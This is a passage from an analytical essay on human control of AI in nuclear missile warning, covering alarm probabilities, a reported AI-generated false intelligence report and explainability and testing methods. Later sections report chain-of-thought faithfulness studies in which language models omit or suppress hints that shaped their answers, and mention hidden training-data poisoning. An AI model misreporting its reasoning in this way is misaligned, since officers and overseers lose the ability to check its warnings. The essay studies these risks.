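The arithmetic also shows that the tendency Saltini observed, which looks like confirmation bias, is partly sound reasoning. Someone who has good reason to think an attack is likely *should* believe an alarm more readily. This becomes an error if the model's output already accounts for the crisis. Suppose a model that uses intelligence reports as well as sensor data displays 91 per cent, with the crisis already included. An officer who doesn't know this might adjust for the crisis again. In the example the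 crisis made an attack 1,000 times as likely, and applying that factor a second time raises 91 per cent to 99.99. With an opaque model, the officer may have no way of finding out that the figure already includes the crisis.

The example assumes that the false-alarm rate stays the same in a crisis, which is doubtful. Messmer points out that there is little data from nuclear crises to train a model on, and there is equally little to test one with. If false alarms became ten times as common, the chance of a real attack would again be about 50 per cent rather than 91, but the warning on the screen would look the same.

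Ratifying every alarm would be disastrous even with a model this good, because it would lead to a launch on a false alarm about once every 11 years. Saltini and Pan suggest, as an example of a safety target, keeping the chance of an accidental launch below 1 in 10 million per year. To meet that target with this model, the people and other safeguards in the chain would have to stop all but about one in 900,000 of its false alarms. People who can use only the state of world politics to decide whether to accept an alarm are unlikely to manage that, particularly in a crisis, when the political situation would favour accepting it.

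### Knowledge that comes through other models

The same table contains the most serious objection to the view. The difference between 1 per cent and 91 per cent came entirely from what the officer knew about the world, so a person with independent knowledge can greatly affect the outcome without understanding the model. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile alert false in 1983, relied partly on knowledge of this kind.

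Defenders of the view can reply that this knowledge increasingly comes through models too. An officer or president learns about a crisis from briefings, intelligence summaries and news, and people are starting to use AI to produce all of them. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the American military's Maven system collates data from many sources and recommends possible moves. Since late 2024 it has included Claude, Anthropic's language model, and commanders use the two together to draw up target lists. If leaders used such a model to judge how a crisis might escalate, it would influence the estimate that determines which row of the table applies.

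A second model is a poor check on the first if both tend to make the same mistakes. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call this dependence "algorithmic monoculture" and argue that it removes the variety of thinking that lets people notice what shared models miss. An officer who treats a warning and an intelligence summary as independent would multiply the odds twice for what may be one piece of evidence.

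Checking raw information directly, without the models, may help less than it once did. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, warned at an August 2026 conference that simple AI deception tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). A video of a foreign leader ordering an attack, or denying one, would be weaker evidence than it would have been ten years ago.

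The most concrete case so far comes from outside the nuclear warning system. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed in September that the report was false. A chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, The Jerusalem Post's summary of their CNN story. Armed personnel were planning to board the ship, and military aircraft were in the air, before it emerged that AI had generated the report. One source told CNN that it "almost started a war". *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) stresses that humans were directly supervising the model at the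 time.

Defenders of the ratify-or-ignore view can cite the first half of this story as support. A human analyst passed on a model's false statement, which then looked like ordinary intelligence, and forces began to move on it. Had a missile warning arrived that day, officers would have judged it against a political background that included the report. The second half helps defenders less, because somebody caught the error. To stop the operation, it seems people only had to discover that a chatbot was behind the report, without explaining how the chatbot had gone wrong. But planning to board a ship presumably allows more time for such a discovery than a missile in flight does.

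The reply works better for presidents than for warning crews. A president's sense of how likely an attack is comes almost entirely from other people's reports, and models may have shaped many of them. A crew member who telephones a radar site is still asking a different person about a different instrument. As long as the procedure includes such calls and the radar's processing doesn't depend on the satellite report, the crew has independent knowledge that no language model has influenced.

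### Telling leaders where AI was used

Jack Shanahan's position is close to this reply. His 2025 article treated automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, as a danger that grows with stress and lack of time. His emphasis had shifted a year later, when he gave a speech in Washington, *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (Shanahan, 2026). He said that advanced models increase automation bias but also bring something "more insidious", which he called "epistemic capture". His main message was that the worst nuclear risks from AI may come from its "shaping what commanders believe to be true" rather than from direct authority over the weapons.

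If that is right, the view that an officer must either ratify or ignore a machine's warning is too optimistic, because it assumes the officer has an independent judgment to compare with the output. An officer whose beliefs about the crisis already come from models might find a false warning convincing and feel no pressure to defer to a machine. In the example, this officer would be sure that the chance of attack was 1 in 1,000 and would have no reason to doubt the alarm.

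Shanahan proposes disclosing the use of generative AI in nuclear assessments, but he recognises that this could miss some uses, because a model's output can reach nuclear planners through a broader assessment, "sometimes without explicit attribution". He therefore wants studies, done before any crisis, of how AI in conventional systems could influence nuclear decisions, from the most likely routes to the most dangerous. Senior civilian and military leaders would see the results. He concludes that leaders must understand what part AI played, if any, in the intelligence and recommendations they receive.

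Disclosing that a model helped to write an assessment can show whether two reports are independent, and so whether the second should count as confirmation of the first. It can also prompt someone to go back to the source, which may be what happened with the Chinese ship. But a president told of the model's role still wouldn't know why it reached its conclusion, so disclosure wouldn't supply the reasons that are missing according to the ratify-or-ignore argument.

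A label saying only that AI was involved would probably lose its value quickly, because if nearly every briefing involves AI at some stage, the label doesn't help a leader choose which parts to doubt. A more useful label would show which statements rest on a model alone and which a person has checked against the original data. Nobody could compile that information between the satellite's first report and the president's decision, so the staff who prepare assessments would have to record it routinely, and the briefing would need a line for it.

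## The view that models can be built to show their reasons

Leaders who are told that a model helped to write an assessment still do not know the model's reasons. Some engineers and defence officials think the software itself could supply those reasons, and they regard opacity as an engineering problem that designers can solve before a system goes into service. If they are right, the ratify-or-ignore argument loses its second step, because the claim that an opaque model gives no reasons anyone on duty can contest would be a criticism of bad design.

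*AI In The Line Of Fire*, an article on AI in decisions about nuclear weapons, calls for AI whose logic is "understandable, traceable, and reviewable by human actors", so that people can examine the assumptions behind a recommendation. The Pentagon also made traceability one of the five AI principles it adopted in 2020, and the Defense Innovation Unit asked for transparent reasoning in its 2026 call. But the Pentagon's principle is mainly about auditable methods, data sources and documentation. An investigator could use those after a false alarm, but an officer couldn't learn from them why a network had given one hot spot a score of 0.93.

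### DARPA's programme

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, spent four years trying to get explanations of individual outputs. Gunning presented the plan to prospective bidders in August 2016, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. The research began the following May and ended in 2021, according to Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*.

Gunning and Aha's 2019 paper, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describes a programme in which 11 teams were developing explainable systems. In their example, an existing system shown a picture of a cat would report a cat with a probability of 0.93. The system they wanted would add that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws, and would show which part of the picture contained each feature. In one of the programme's two test problems, which resembles missile warning, an analyst receives recommendations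 from software that often raises false alarms and must decide which to pursue.

The teams followed three strategies. Some altered neural networks to make their internal features easier to name. Some used models whose structure people can read. Others treated the model as a black box, fed it many inputs, and inferred a simpler model from the outputs.

DARPA's web page *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* promised a library of software that others could refine for defence or commercial use. In a 2021 retrospective, the programme's managers concluded that there was no universal solution, because different users need different explanations. One university team compared four combinations of explanations and found that none was clearly best. The team then wondered whether users struggled to form a coherent picture of the AI because the AI had no coherent model of its task.

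The programme therefore left behind a range of methods. They differ a good deal in what they would offer a warning crew.

### One track, explained four ways

Suppose an infrared satellite has followed a hot spot for 120 seconds. The hot spot is about as bright as a large missile, is heading north over the Arctic, and rose from a point 15 kilometres from a known missile field. A neural network gives it a score of 0.93, and any score above 0.80 raises an alarm. In fact, the rocket is carrying a weather satellite into polar orbit from a new civilian pad. The crew has about 30 seconds to label the launch.

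The gradient is the explanation that takes the least computation. It measures how much the score would change if each input changed slightly. Another second of burn might raise the score by 0.003. A one-degree change in heading might make no difference, because the network gives the same score to any roughly northward path.

If the network uses the satellite's images rather than four summary numbers, the software can colour each pixel according to its gradient, producing a saliency map. A popular variant, Grad-CAM, uses the network's last image-processing layer and colours broad regions. A map that highlighted the edge of a sunlit cloud would give the officer a good reason to doubt the score. In this case, the map would highlight the rocket's plume, as it should, and would not help the officer find the mistake.

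Shapley values measure how much each input contributed to raising the score above the average. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. The software scores the track with every possible combination of inputs, filling in the missing ones with values from past tracks. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes SHAP, a method built on this idea, as the de facto standard. The Shapley value of input *i* is

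φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the average score when the model has only the inputs in the set S. The sum covers every set S that leaves out input *i*. The first bracket is a weight that makes every order of adding the inputs count equally. The second is how much the average score changes when input *i* is added to S.

Suppose the average score with no inputs is 0.05. Brightness always adds 0.08, burn time adds 0.20 and the launch site adds 0.10. Heading alone adds nothing, because many harmless objects move north, but a northward heading from near a missile field adds another 0.50. The total score is 0.93.

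Heading therefore adds 0.50 to any set that already contains the launch site, and nothing to the others. Four sets contain the site: the site alone, the site with brightness, the site with burn time, and all three. Their weights are 1/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4, which add up to one half, so the Shapley value of heading is half of 0.50, or 0.25. The launch site gets the other 0.25 as well as its own 0.10.

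The officer would see four bars: launch site 0.35, heading 0.25, burn time 0.20 and brightness 0.08. They add up to 0.88, the gap between the average score and this one. The longest bar is for the launch site, and anyone who knew about the civilian pad could object immediately. But the bars don't show that heading matters only in combination with the site.

Four inputs have 16 combinations, but a network with 40 inputs has about 1.1 trillion, and scoring them all at a million a second would take nearly 13 days. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute in general, so no known method stays fast as the number of inputs grows. Practical software uses approximations, such as Kernel SHAP and Deep SHAP, which *Choose Your Explanation* (2024) describes. Scoring a few thousand combinations would take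 a fraction of a second, but the bars would be slightly inaccurate.

According to the same survey, Shapley values can mislead even when the arithmetic is exact, for example when inputs are correlated. Large rockets tend to burn both brightly and for a long time. If the software combines a large rocket's brightness with a small one's burn time, it scores a rocket that doesn't exist. LIME, another common method, fits a simple formula to the scores of many slightly altered copies of an input and has the same weakness. Lu, Gursoy and colleagues tried to correct this in *Explainable AI for Radar Resource Management* (2025) by using deep learning to produce the copies.

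A counterfactual is a small change to the track that would have prevented the alarm. The screen might show that there would have been no alarm if the burn had been 40 seconds shorter. An officer could then ask whether the rocket might really have burned for only 80 seconds. That could happen if the tracking software had joined a brush fire and a short-range rocket into one track, and someone at the ground station could check the raw images for that. In this example the burn time is correct, so checking it would not reveal the mistake. A counterfactual about how far the launch site was from the missile field would have revealed it. Many small changes could each prevent an alarm, and a designer has to decide beforehand which one the officer sees.

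The software could also search its archive for the tracks most like this one and show what they turned out to be. The five nearest might be two missile tests and three satellite launches, for example. This might be the most useful display for the crew, because it suggests the right answer in terms they already use. But it could also be the most dangerous in a real attack, because the archive contains no nuclear missile attacks. The nearest matches would still be tests and satellite launches, which might reassure an officer.

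### Models that need no separate explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that when the stakes are high, engineers should build models people can read instead of trying to explain opaque ones. A separate explanation must be wrong about the original model in some cases, because if it always matched, nobody would need the original. The user can't tell which cases those are.

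For the weather-satellite track, a readable model might be a score sheet with points that a program had fitted to past data:

- Launch within 20 kilometres of a known missile field: 3 points
- Heading that could reach North America: 2 points
- Burn longer than 100 seconds: 2 points
- Brightness in the range of a large missile: 1 point

The system raises an alarm at 6 points, and this track gets 8. An officer who knows about the civilian pad can cross out the first line, which leaves 5 points and no alarm. The correction takes a few seconds and requires no knowledge of statistics. Because the sheet is the model, the officer doesn't have to trust a separate explanation.

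The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Gunning and Aha saw an "inherent tension" between performance and explainability, and drew a graph showing deep learning as the most accurate method and decision trees as the most explainable. They called the graph notional, meaning that it didn't plot measurements. Rudin reprinted a version of it from DARPA's original announcement and called it fictional. Rudin's main counterexample came from criminal justice, where a few rules based mostly on age and past offences predicted re-arrest about as well as a widely used commercial program.

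Rudin's case is strongest when the inputs are already meaningful quantities, as they are in the Space Force's false-track software. It is weaker for raw images, where a network has to learn what to measure. The software's developers could settle whether the case holds for missile tracks by training a readable model and a neural network on the same 100,000 tracks and comparing their errors. The opaque network might be justified if it missed even a few fewer launches, but it would be hard to defend if it did no better.

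Some recent designs are only partly readable. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) describes a system for fighter pilots that classifies aircraft and missiles into eight types from short stretches of their tracks. Several learned classifiers, including neural networks, estimate the type. If they conflict, the system reports a set of possible types. Predefined rules and a decision tree then label the target hostile, non-hostile or suspicious. The system got the type right 88 per cent of the time and the intent 93 per cent, on data that the team had generated because no public data existed. A pilot could question the rules about intent, but not the neural networks that help identify the type.

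Radar researchers have also tried to make the inputs more readable. *MFN Decomposition and Related Metrics for High-Resolution Range Profiles Generative Models* (2026) splits a radar profile, a one-dimensional trace of the echoes from a target, into a mask, features and noise. The aim is to train a classifier that the noise can't influence. An engineer could then rule out noise in advance as a reason for the classifier's answer, even if the rest of the classifier stayed opaque.

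### Reasons in words, and traces of the computation

A language model can write its reasons in ordinary sentences. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Achieve Explainable and Training-Free One-shot HRRP ATR*, tried this on radar profiles of aircraft. They converted each profile into a list of the positions and strengths of its peaks. They showed a language model one labelled example of each of three aircraft, then asked it to identify a fourth profile and give detailed reasons. The best models were right about 76 per cent of the time on simulated profiles and 58 per cent on real measurements, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. These models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

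The team measured whether the model's answers were right, but not whether the written reasons had produced them. A sentence like "the strong peak near the nose matches the second example" could be an accurate account of how the model reached its answer, or just a plausible explanation for an answer it reached some other way.

For the weather-satellite launch, a language model might write that the rocket rose from a known missile field. An officer could check that statement against a map and find it false. Written reasons are useful even if they don't describe how the model works, because a false statement gives the officer reason to doubt the warning.

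Interpretability researchers try to trace how a network computes its answer. They break its internal activity into features that people can name, then follow which features strengthen or weaken others. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) did this for one of the company's Claude models. When the model added 36 and 59, one path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school, which was not the method it had used.

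A trace could in principle expose an error that no other method would find, such as the network treating the civilian pad as part of the missile field. But in 2025 the researchers got a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and understanding one short prompt could take hours. Tracing is therefore a tool for laboratories and accident investigators, at least until somebody automates most of the work.

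The times in the table are rough estimates for the invented track, assuming that engineers have prepared the displays and the crew has practised with them.

| Method | What the officer would see | Time to compute | Time to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient or saliency map | Coloured patches on the image, or a ranked list | Milliseconds | 2 to 5 seconds |
| Shapley values | Four bars that add up to the gap between this score and the average | Under a second, with shortcuts | 5 to 10 seconds |
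| Counterfactual | One sentence | Under a second | 3 to 5 seconds |
| Past examples | Five tracks and what they turned out to be | Under a second | 15 to 30 seconds |
| Readable model | A score sheet with the points filled in | Instant | 5 to 10 seconds |
| Written reasons | A paragraph of about 100 words | Seconds, or minutes with long reasoning | About 25 seconds |
| Internal trace | A diagram of linked features | Hours of expert work | Minutes or more |

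For most of the methods, reading the output takes much longer than computing it. A crew could use only one or two of these displays in 30 seconds, so designers would have to choose among them without knowing which error the next false alarm will contain.

### Radar networks that recognised the background

The best evidence that explanation methods can find a serious fault comes from radar images of vehicles. MSTAR, a public collection from the 1990s, contains images of ten types of military vehicle on grassland. Neural networks identify the vehicles with about 99 per cent accuracy, but researchers have found that much of this accuracy doesn't depend on the vehicle.

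Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, divided each radar image into the vehicle, its shadow and the surrounding ground. With only three regions, they could calculate Shapley values from eight combinations. In eight networks with test accuracies between 93 and 98 per cent, the ground accounted for between 27 and 50 per cent of the attribution. The most accurate network relied on the ground the most, and a buyer who compared only accuracy scores would have picked it.

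In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the middle of each MSTAR image, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A modern network trained on these frames still identified the missing vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing. On a larger collection with 40 types of civilian vehicle, a network scored 96.8 per cent on the scenes it had trained on but 22.8 per cent on new ones. Removing the background from both the training and the test images raised accuracy on the new scenes to 30.8 per cent, so the background had been misleading the network.

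Pretraining on about 180,000 radar images didn't fix the problem. The pretrained and ordinary networks both scored 99.1 per cent on complete MSTAR images, but the pretrained one scored about six points higher on images with the vehicle removed. It had learned more about the ground, which the standard test didn't show.

Missile-warning models could have the same weakness. Most of the real launches available for training are tests, and countries conduct many of their tests from a few ranges. A network might partly learn to recognise the terrain and weather around those ranges. It would then do very well on next year's tests and badly on missiles launched from operational silos, where an attack would come from. It is not publicly known whether any warning model does this.

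These studies support the engineers' view more strongly for the months before a system enters service than for the officer on duty. Li and colleagues had no deadline and averaged over many images whose correct labels they knew. Explanation methods also weren't strictly necessary to discover that classifiers were relying on the background. Shaya credits Schumacher and colleagues with showing this in 2004 and 2005, years before anyone applied Grad-CAM or Shapley values to these images. Shaya's own test is to cover part of the picture and measure how accurate the classifier remains.

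Published work on infrared images is further from missile warning. *Using Convolutional Neural Networks for Relative Pose Estimation of a Non-Cooperative Spacecraft* (2021) applied Grad-CAM to simulated thermal images of Envisat, a dead satellite, to see why a network had misjudged its orientation. The simulated camera was 50 metres away, so the target had far more visible structure than a distant rocket plume.

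### Whether the explanation is true of the model

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually drove the model's output. People can't judge this by whether the explanation looks sensible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that have become standard. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redraws the saliency map, which should change completely if it describes what the network has learned. The second compares maps from a properly trained network with maps from a network trained on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise.

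Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which produce sharper and more attractive maps, failed because their maps hardly changed when the network was randomized. Both methods behaved much like edge detectors, which outline the objects in a picture without using a trained network, so an engineer could have studied their maps for weeks without learning anything about the model.

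Two other methods gave mixed results. Their maps still looked like the object after the randomisation had destroyed the numerical pattern. The effect was strongest for pictures with a blank background, such as handwritten digits on black. An infrared image of a rocket plume against a cold, dark background is similar. Some maps would highlight the plume whatever the network had learned, because there is little else in the image, and a crew would probably find that reassuring.

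Later work has weakened the case for using the tests to rank methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the data and the task. On images with several objects, where only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed too. Researchers still use the original procedure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to an image classifier designed to be readable patch by patch, and the classifier's maps changed a great deal when the weights were random, as they should. Researchers are also still developing saliency maps for radar. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) offers a new method because Grad-CAM's maps leave out details of the target. Passing the randomisation tests shows that a map depends on the model, but the map may still miss what mattered most.

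Faithful methods can also disagree. On the weather-satellite track, heading has a gradient of zero and a Shapley value of 0.25. Both are correct. The gradient is zero because a slightly different heading would have made no difference, and the Shapley value is higher because having no information about heading would have made a large one. Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) and found that most had encountered such conflicts and had no principled way to resolve them. A warning crew shouldn't have to resolve one in 30 seconds, so designers would need to choose one method and teach the crew exactly what it measures.

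Written reasons are harder to test because they can mention anything. The usual experiment adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a note that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint has influenced it, and a faithful account of its reasoning should mention the hint. In tests published in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 per cent.

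Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and training method and model family predicted them better than size did. A newer DeepSeek model had the highest rate, which suggests that low rates aren't inevitable. Rates from different studies are only roughly comparable, however. Young reports that three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

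Two of Young's results matter particularly for a command post. When the hint was an opinion attributed to the user or an authority, the reasoning mentioned it only 53.9 per cent of the time. An officer who typed that the commander suspected an attack might therefore get back an assessment that relied on this remark without mentioning it. The models also acknowledged the hint less often in their final answers, the part a busy officer would read, than in their preliminary reasoning. By a count of keywords, about 87.5 per cent of the preliminary reasoning acknowledged it, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. Young takes this as a sign that the models suppress the admission, though final answers are also shorter and leave out a lot.

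Reading the full reasoning might not solve the problem. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step in a chain of reasoning mattered. They stopped small open models after each step in a mathematics problem, let them finish 50 times, and counted how often the models reached the same final answer. One sentence about looking for a possible error had no effect, but a very similar sentence later raised the chance of the eventual answer from about 52 to 94 per cent. Other language models, asked to pick out the important steps from the text, did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible. A judge trained for the task came close to that limit when the final answer was wrong, but did poorly when the answer was right.

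Some results from the same experiments are encouraging for the engineers. On the hardest problems, nearly every response contained at least one step that clearly changed the outcome, while on easy ones the reasoning was often superfluous. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts a mistake into the reasoning and checks whether the answer follows it, and also finds that the difficulty of the task affects how much the reasoning matters. Written reasoning may therefore be most informative when the model can't reach an answer without it. Judging an ambiguous launch could be such a task, but results in mathematics can't establish that it is.

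With a small track classifier, an officer could immediately test the reason displayed for an alarm. If the bars on the screen showed the launch site as the main reason, the officer could press a button to remove the site and score the track again. In the invented example, the score would drop from 0.93 to 0.33. That would confirm within a second that the alarm depended on the site, and the officer could spend the remaining time finding out what was there. By contrast, Du and colleagues' method would need 15,000 new completions to test a chain of 300 steps.

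## The view that tested reliability matters more than explanation

Some philosophers and defence writers think that a model's error rate matters more than the reasons for its scores. An officer who learns what drove a score still doesn't know how often such scores are wrong. Most members of a warning crew couldn't explain how a radar processes its signals, but they trust it because it has worked for a long time. Officers could come to trust a learned model the same way, through testing, and would then need to know only when to rely on it.

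If this view is right, the ratify-or-ignore argument fails at its first step, the claim that control requires reasons an officer can contest. A model's proven record gives an officer a good reason to accept its warning, even if the officer has no idea how the model works.

### People are hard to explain too

Tegmark's worry about computerised warnings assumed that human analysts could say how they had reached a conclusion. Kovite (2019), in *I, Black Box*, collects experiments suggesting that people often can't. In one, students memorised pairs of words and were then asked to name a brand of detergent. Those who had seen "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as the others to name Tide, but none mentioned the words when explaining their choice. In another, people picked the more attractive of two photographed women, and the experimenter sometimes secretly switched the pictures before asking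 them why. They noticed the switch only a quarter of the time. When they missed it, they readily gave reasons for choosing the woman they had in fact rejected.

Petrov gave sensible reasons for reporting the 1983 alert as false, including that five missiles were too few for a real attack. He also mentioned a funny feeling in his gut, which Kovite thinks probably counted for more than the reasons, though that is a guess about one man's thinking. The reasons were useful either way, because his superiors could have checked them.

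A person's answer can also be useless. In 2015 American forces attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed about 40 civilians. Before the strike, one of the gunship's crew rightly asked whether the people outside the building might be civilians. The reply, that they were hostile because the Taliban controlled the compound, only repeated the assumption in doubt.

Kovite hopes that explainable AI will turn out to be more transparent than people and therefore easier to correct, and she doesn't conclude that explanation is unimportant. Her evidence supports only the narrower point that an opaque model may be replacing a person who was already fairly opaque. Her hope seems less likely to hold for language models, whose explanations often omit a hint that changed their answer, much as the students' explanations omitted the words.

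### Aspirin and assault dogs

Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that accuracy should come first. His 2019 paper *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and still can't fully explain why lithium steadies people's moods. Convincing theories have also led doctors to useless or harmful treatments. London therefore thinks patients could suffer if hospitals chose a less accurate model because it was easier to explain. He thinks hospitals should instead test carefully whether a model does a particular job well.

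Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, makes a similar case about weapons. Many autonomous weapons, such as missiles that home in on radar transmissions, contain no AI, or AI so simple that anyone with the manual can follow it. For opaque systems, Wood thinks explanations help mainly the engineers who design them and the people who investigate their faults. Whoever uses the system in combat needs to predict what it will do, and in particular when it will fail.

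Wood's model for this is the military assault dog. Nobody can find out a dog's reasons, but a handler who has trained with it for years knows when it is likely to misbehave. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, but doubts that a written guide would help a stranger. The guide might say that Buddy sniffs faster when he knows there is food nearby, but the stranger wouldn't know how fast he usually sniffs. Similarly, an officer who had worked a hundred shifts with a track classifier might learn that its scores tend to be high when the sun is low over Arctic cloud, without ever needing a saliency map.

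Wood also thinks explanations could do harm. A short one may leave out the factor that caused the error, and a long one takes more time than combat allows. Commanders might also cut back on training if they decide that anyone able to read the explanations can operate the system. To show what matters more, Wood cites the American cruiser *Vincennes*, whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter in 1988 and shot it down, killing 290 people. Wood blames poor teamwork between people and machines, and between units, which a more explainable combat system wouldn't have fixed.

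A study that Karen Feigh presented at an Army workshop in 2022 fits this emphasis on the crew. According to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023), people did better at a shared task when they understood more of the situation on which the automation had based its suggestions. They also trusted the automation less and were better at noticing when it was wrong.

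Wood's argument suits a warning crew's ordinary work quite well, since the crew sees real launches on every shift, but it suits a nuclear attack badly. No crew has seen how the model behaves in such an attack, the president has hardly worked with the model at all, and each retraining slightly changes the model the crew has learned to work with. Wood isn't writing about nuclear warning, and assumes that designers will accept more missed targets to avoid hitting the wrong ones. Designers of a warning system can't accept missed attacks so easily, because a missed attack could also be a catastrophe.

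### Which jobs testing can cover

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Stanford researcher Herbert Lin (2025) sets out conditions under which AI is a smaller risk in nuclear work. He offers five principles: people remain the most important part of command and control; the risks of AI depend on a country's forces and plans; treaties limiting AI would be almost impossible to verify; each country can limit the risks from its own AI; and AI can sometimes strengthen human control, for instance by helping screen people who have access to weapons.

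The fourth principle bears on testing. Lin considers a use less risky if mistakes do little harm, companies already do something similar, people have time to review the output, the output can be checked against a clear truth, the rest of the system can run without the AI, and the worst failures can be contained. A filter for false satellite tracks meets some of these conditions because engineers can usually find out what a track was and crews could switch the filter off. An assessment that an attack is under way meets almost none of them, and Lin singles out judging intent as poorly suited to AI.

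Lin therefore supports the reliability view only in part. He thinks a leader with only an AI's high-confidence recommendation to go on would struggle to judge how reliable it was. A good test record helps such a leader only if they know what the tests covered.

*PONI Live Debate* (2025), held at CSIS, a Washington think tank, presented both sides of this argument. Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official who now runs a company, argued for relying more on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). She said that the certified American warning systems already use AI to process data, and that faster processing leaves people more of the 25 to 30 minutes to think. She wanted AI to recognise patterns and work out flight paths, and people to make the judgments.

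Paul Scharre, who argued the opposing side, didn't object to using AI where peacetime tests resemble wartime use. Aircraft land in much the same way in peace and war, and mobile missile launchers look the same. But he thought predicting a surprise attack was a terrible use of AI because there is no data to train or test the model. Self-driving cars improved on the roads where they would later operate, with accidents along the way, but nuclear forces can't learn like that. Scharre most feared a model that works well in peacetime, wins the crew's trust and then fails in a crisis.

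Mineiro conceded the shortage of data. Scharre also said that AI might be right "maybe 80 percent of the time, maybe 90 percent", but that was an offhand figure from January 2025 and is weak evidence of how accurate a purpose-built classifier would be now. Better models still don't solve the problem he raised, because they don't supply any records of nuclear attacks. When an audience member asked whether explainable AI would change his mind, he said that really understanding why a model behaved as it did would be a "gamechanger", but was a long way off.

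Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, is less worried about leaders deferring to machines. He argues that politicians have too much confidence in themselves to hand over the most important decision of their lives or to follow a machine's advice "contrary to their own judgment". That seems plausible, but it doesn't cover a false warning that fits the leader's judgment, as one might in a crisis. Singer doubts that anyone can tell from benchmarks how a model will perform in battle, and he doesn't argue that testing makes AI safe for this work. He worries more about arms races, misperception and weapons that leave leaders less time.

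### What assurance before use consists of

Engineers usually start by running the model on a test set, a collection of recorded tracks that they kept out of training, and counting the errors. This is cheap and quick, but a test set often has the same flaws as the training data. The radar networks that recognised the ground instead of the vehicle scored 99 per cent in this kind of test.

Live missile launches are a harder test. The model can run alongside the existing software for months without its output reaching the crew, while engineers compare its labels with what each launch turned out to be. Engineers also simulate events that haven't happened, feeding artificial tracks of a large attack into the system to see whether the model recognises them, though this measures performance only against what the engineers think an attack would look like.

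In red-teaming, people try to make the model fail, perhaps with decoys or corrupted inputs. Scharre warned in the debate that an enemy could tamper with training data and leave a hidden fault that ordinary tests wouldn't reveal. A red team aware of this danger could look for signs of tampering but might not find them.

Certification is a formal decision that the evidence is good enough for a particular use. Heather Frase, then at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Army workshop that test designers rely on what they already know about a type of system. Radar has had 80 years of gradual changes, testing and use, while AI has very little comparable history. Frase suggested copying the way American regulators approve medical devices, with more testing for riskier devices and continued monitoring after approval. A missile-warning model would presumably belong in the riskiest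 category.

A fail-safe review is a periodic, independent examination of a country's whole nuclear system, rather than a single program, for ways someone might use a weapon by accident or without authority. Congress ordered one in 2022, and it ended in 2024 with a briefing to Congress, according to NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*. Any nuclear-armed state can carry out its own review without negotiating with the others.

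NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for a new round of fail-safe reviews that covers AI. Isabelle Williams notes in it that past reviews assumed technologies could be "adequately tested and validated", and thinks this may no longer be true. Her doubt is a problem for the reliability view, particularly because NTI wants more reviews.

### What American law asks for

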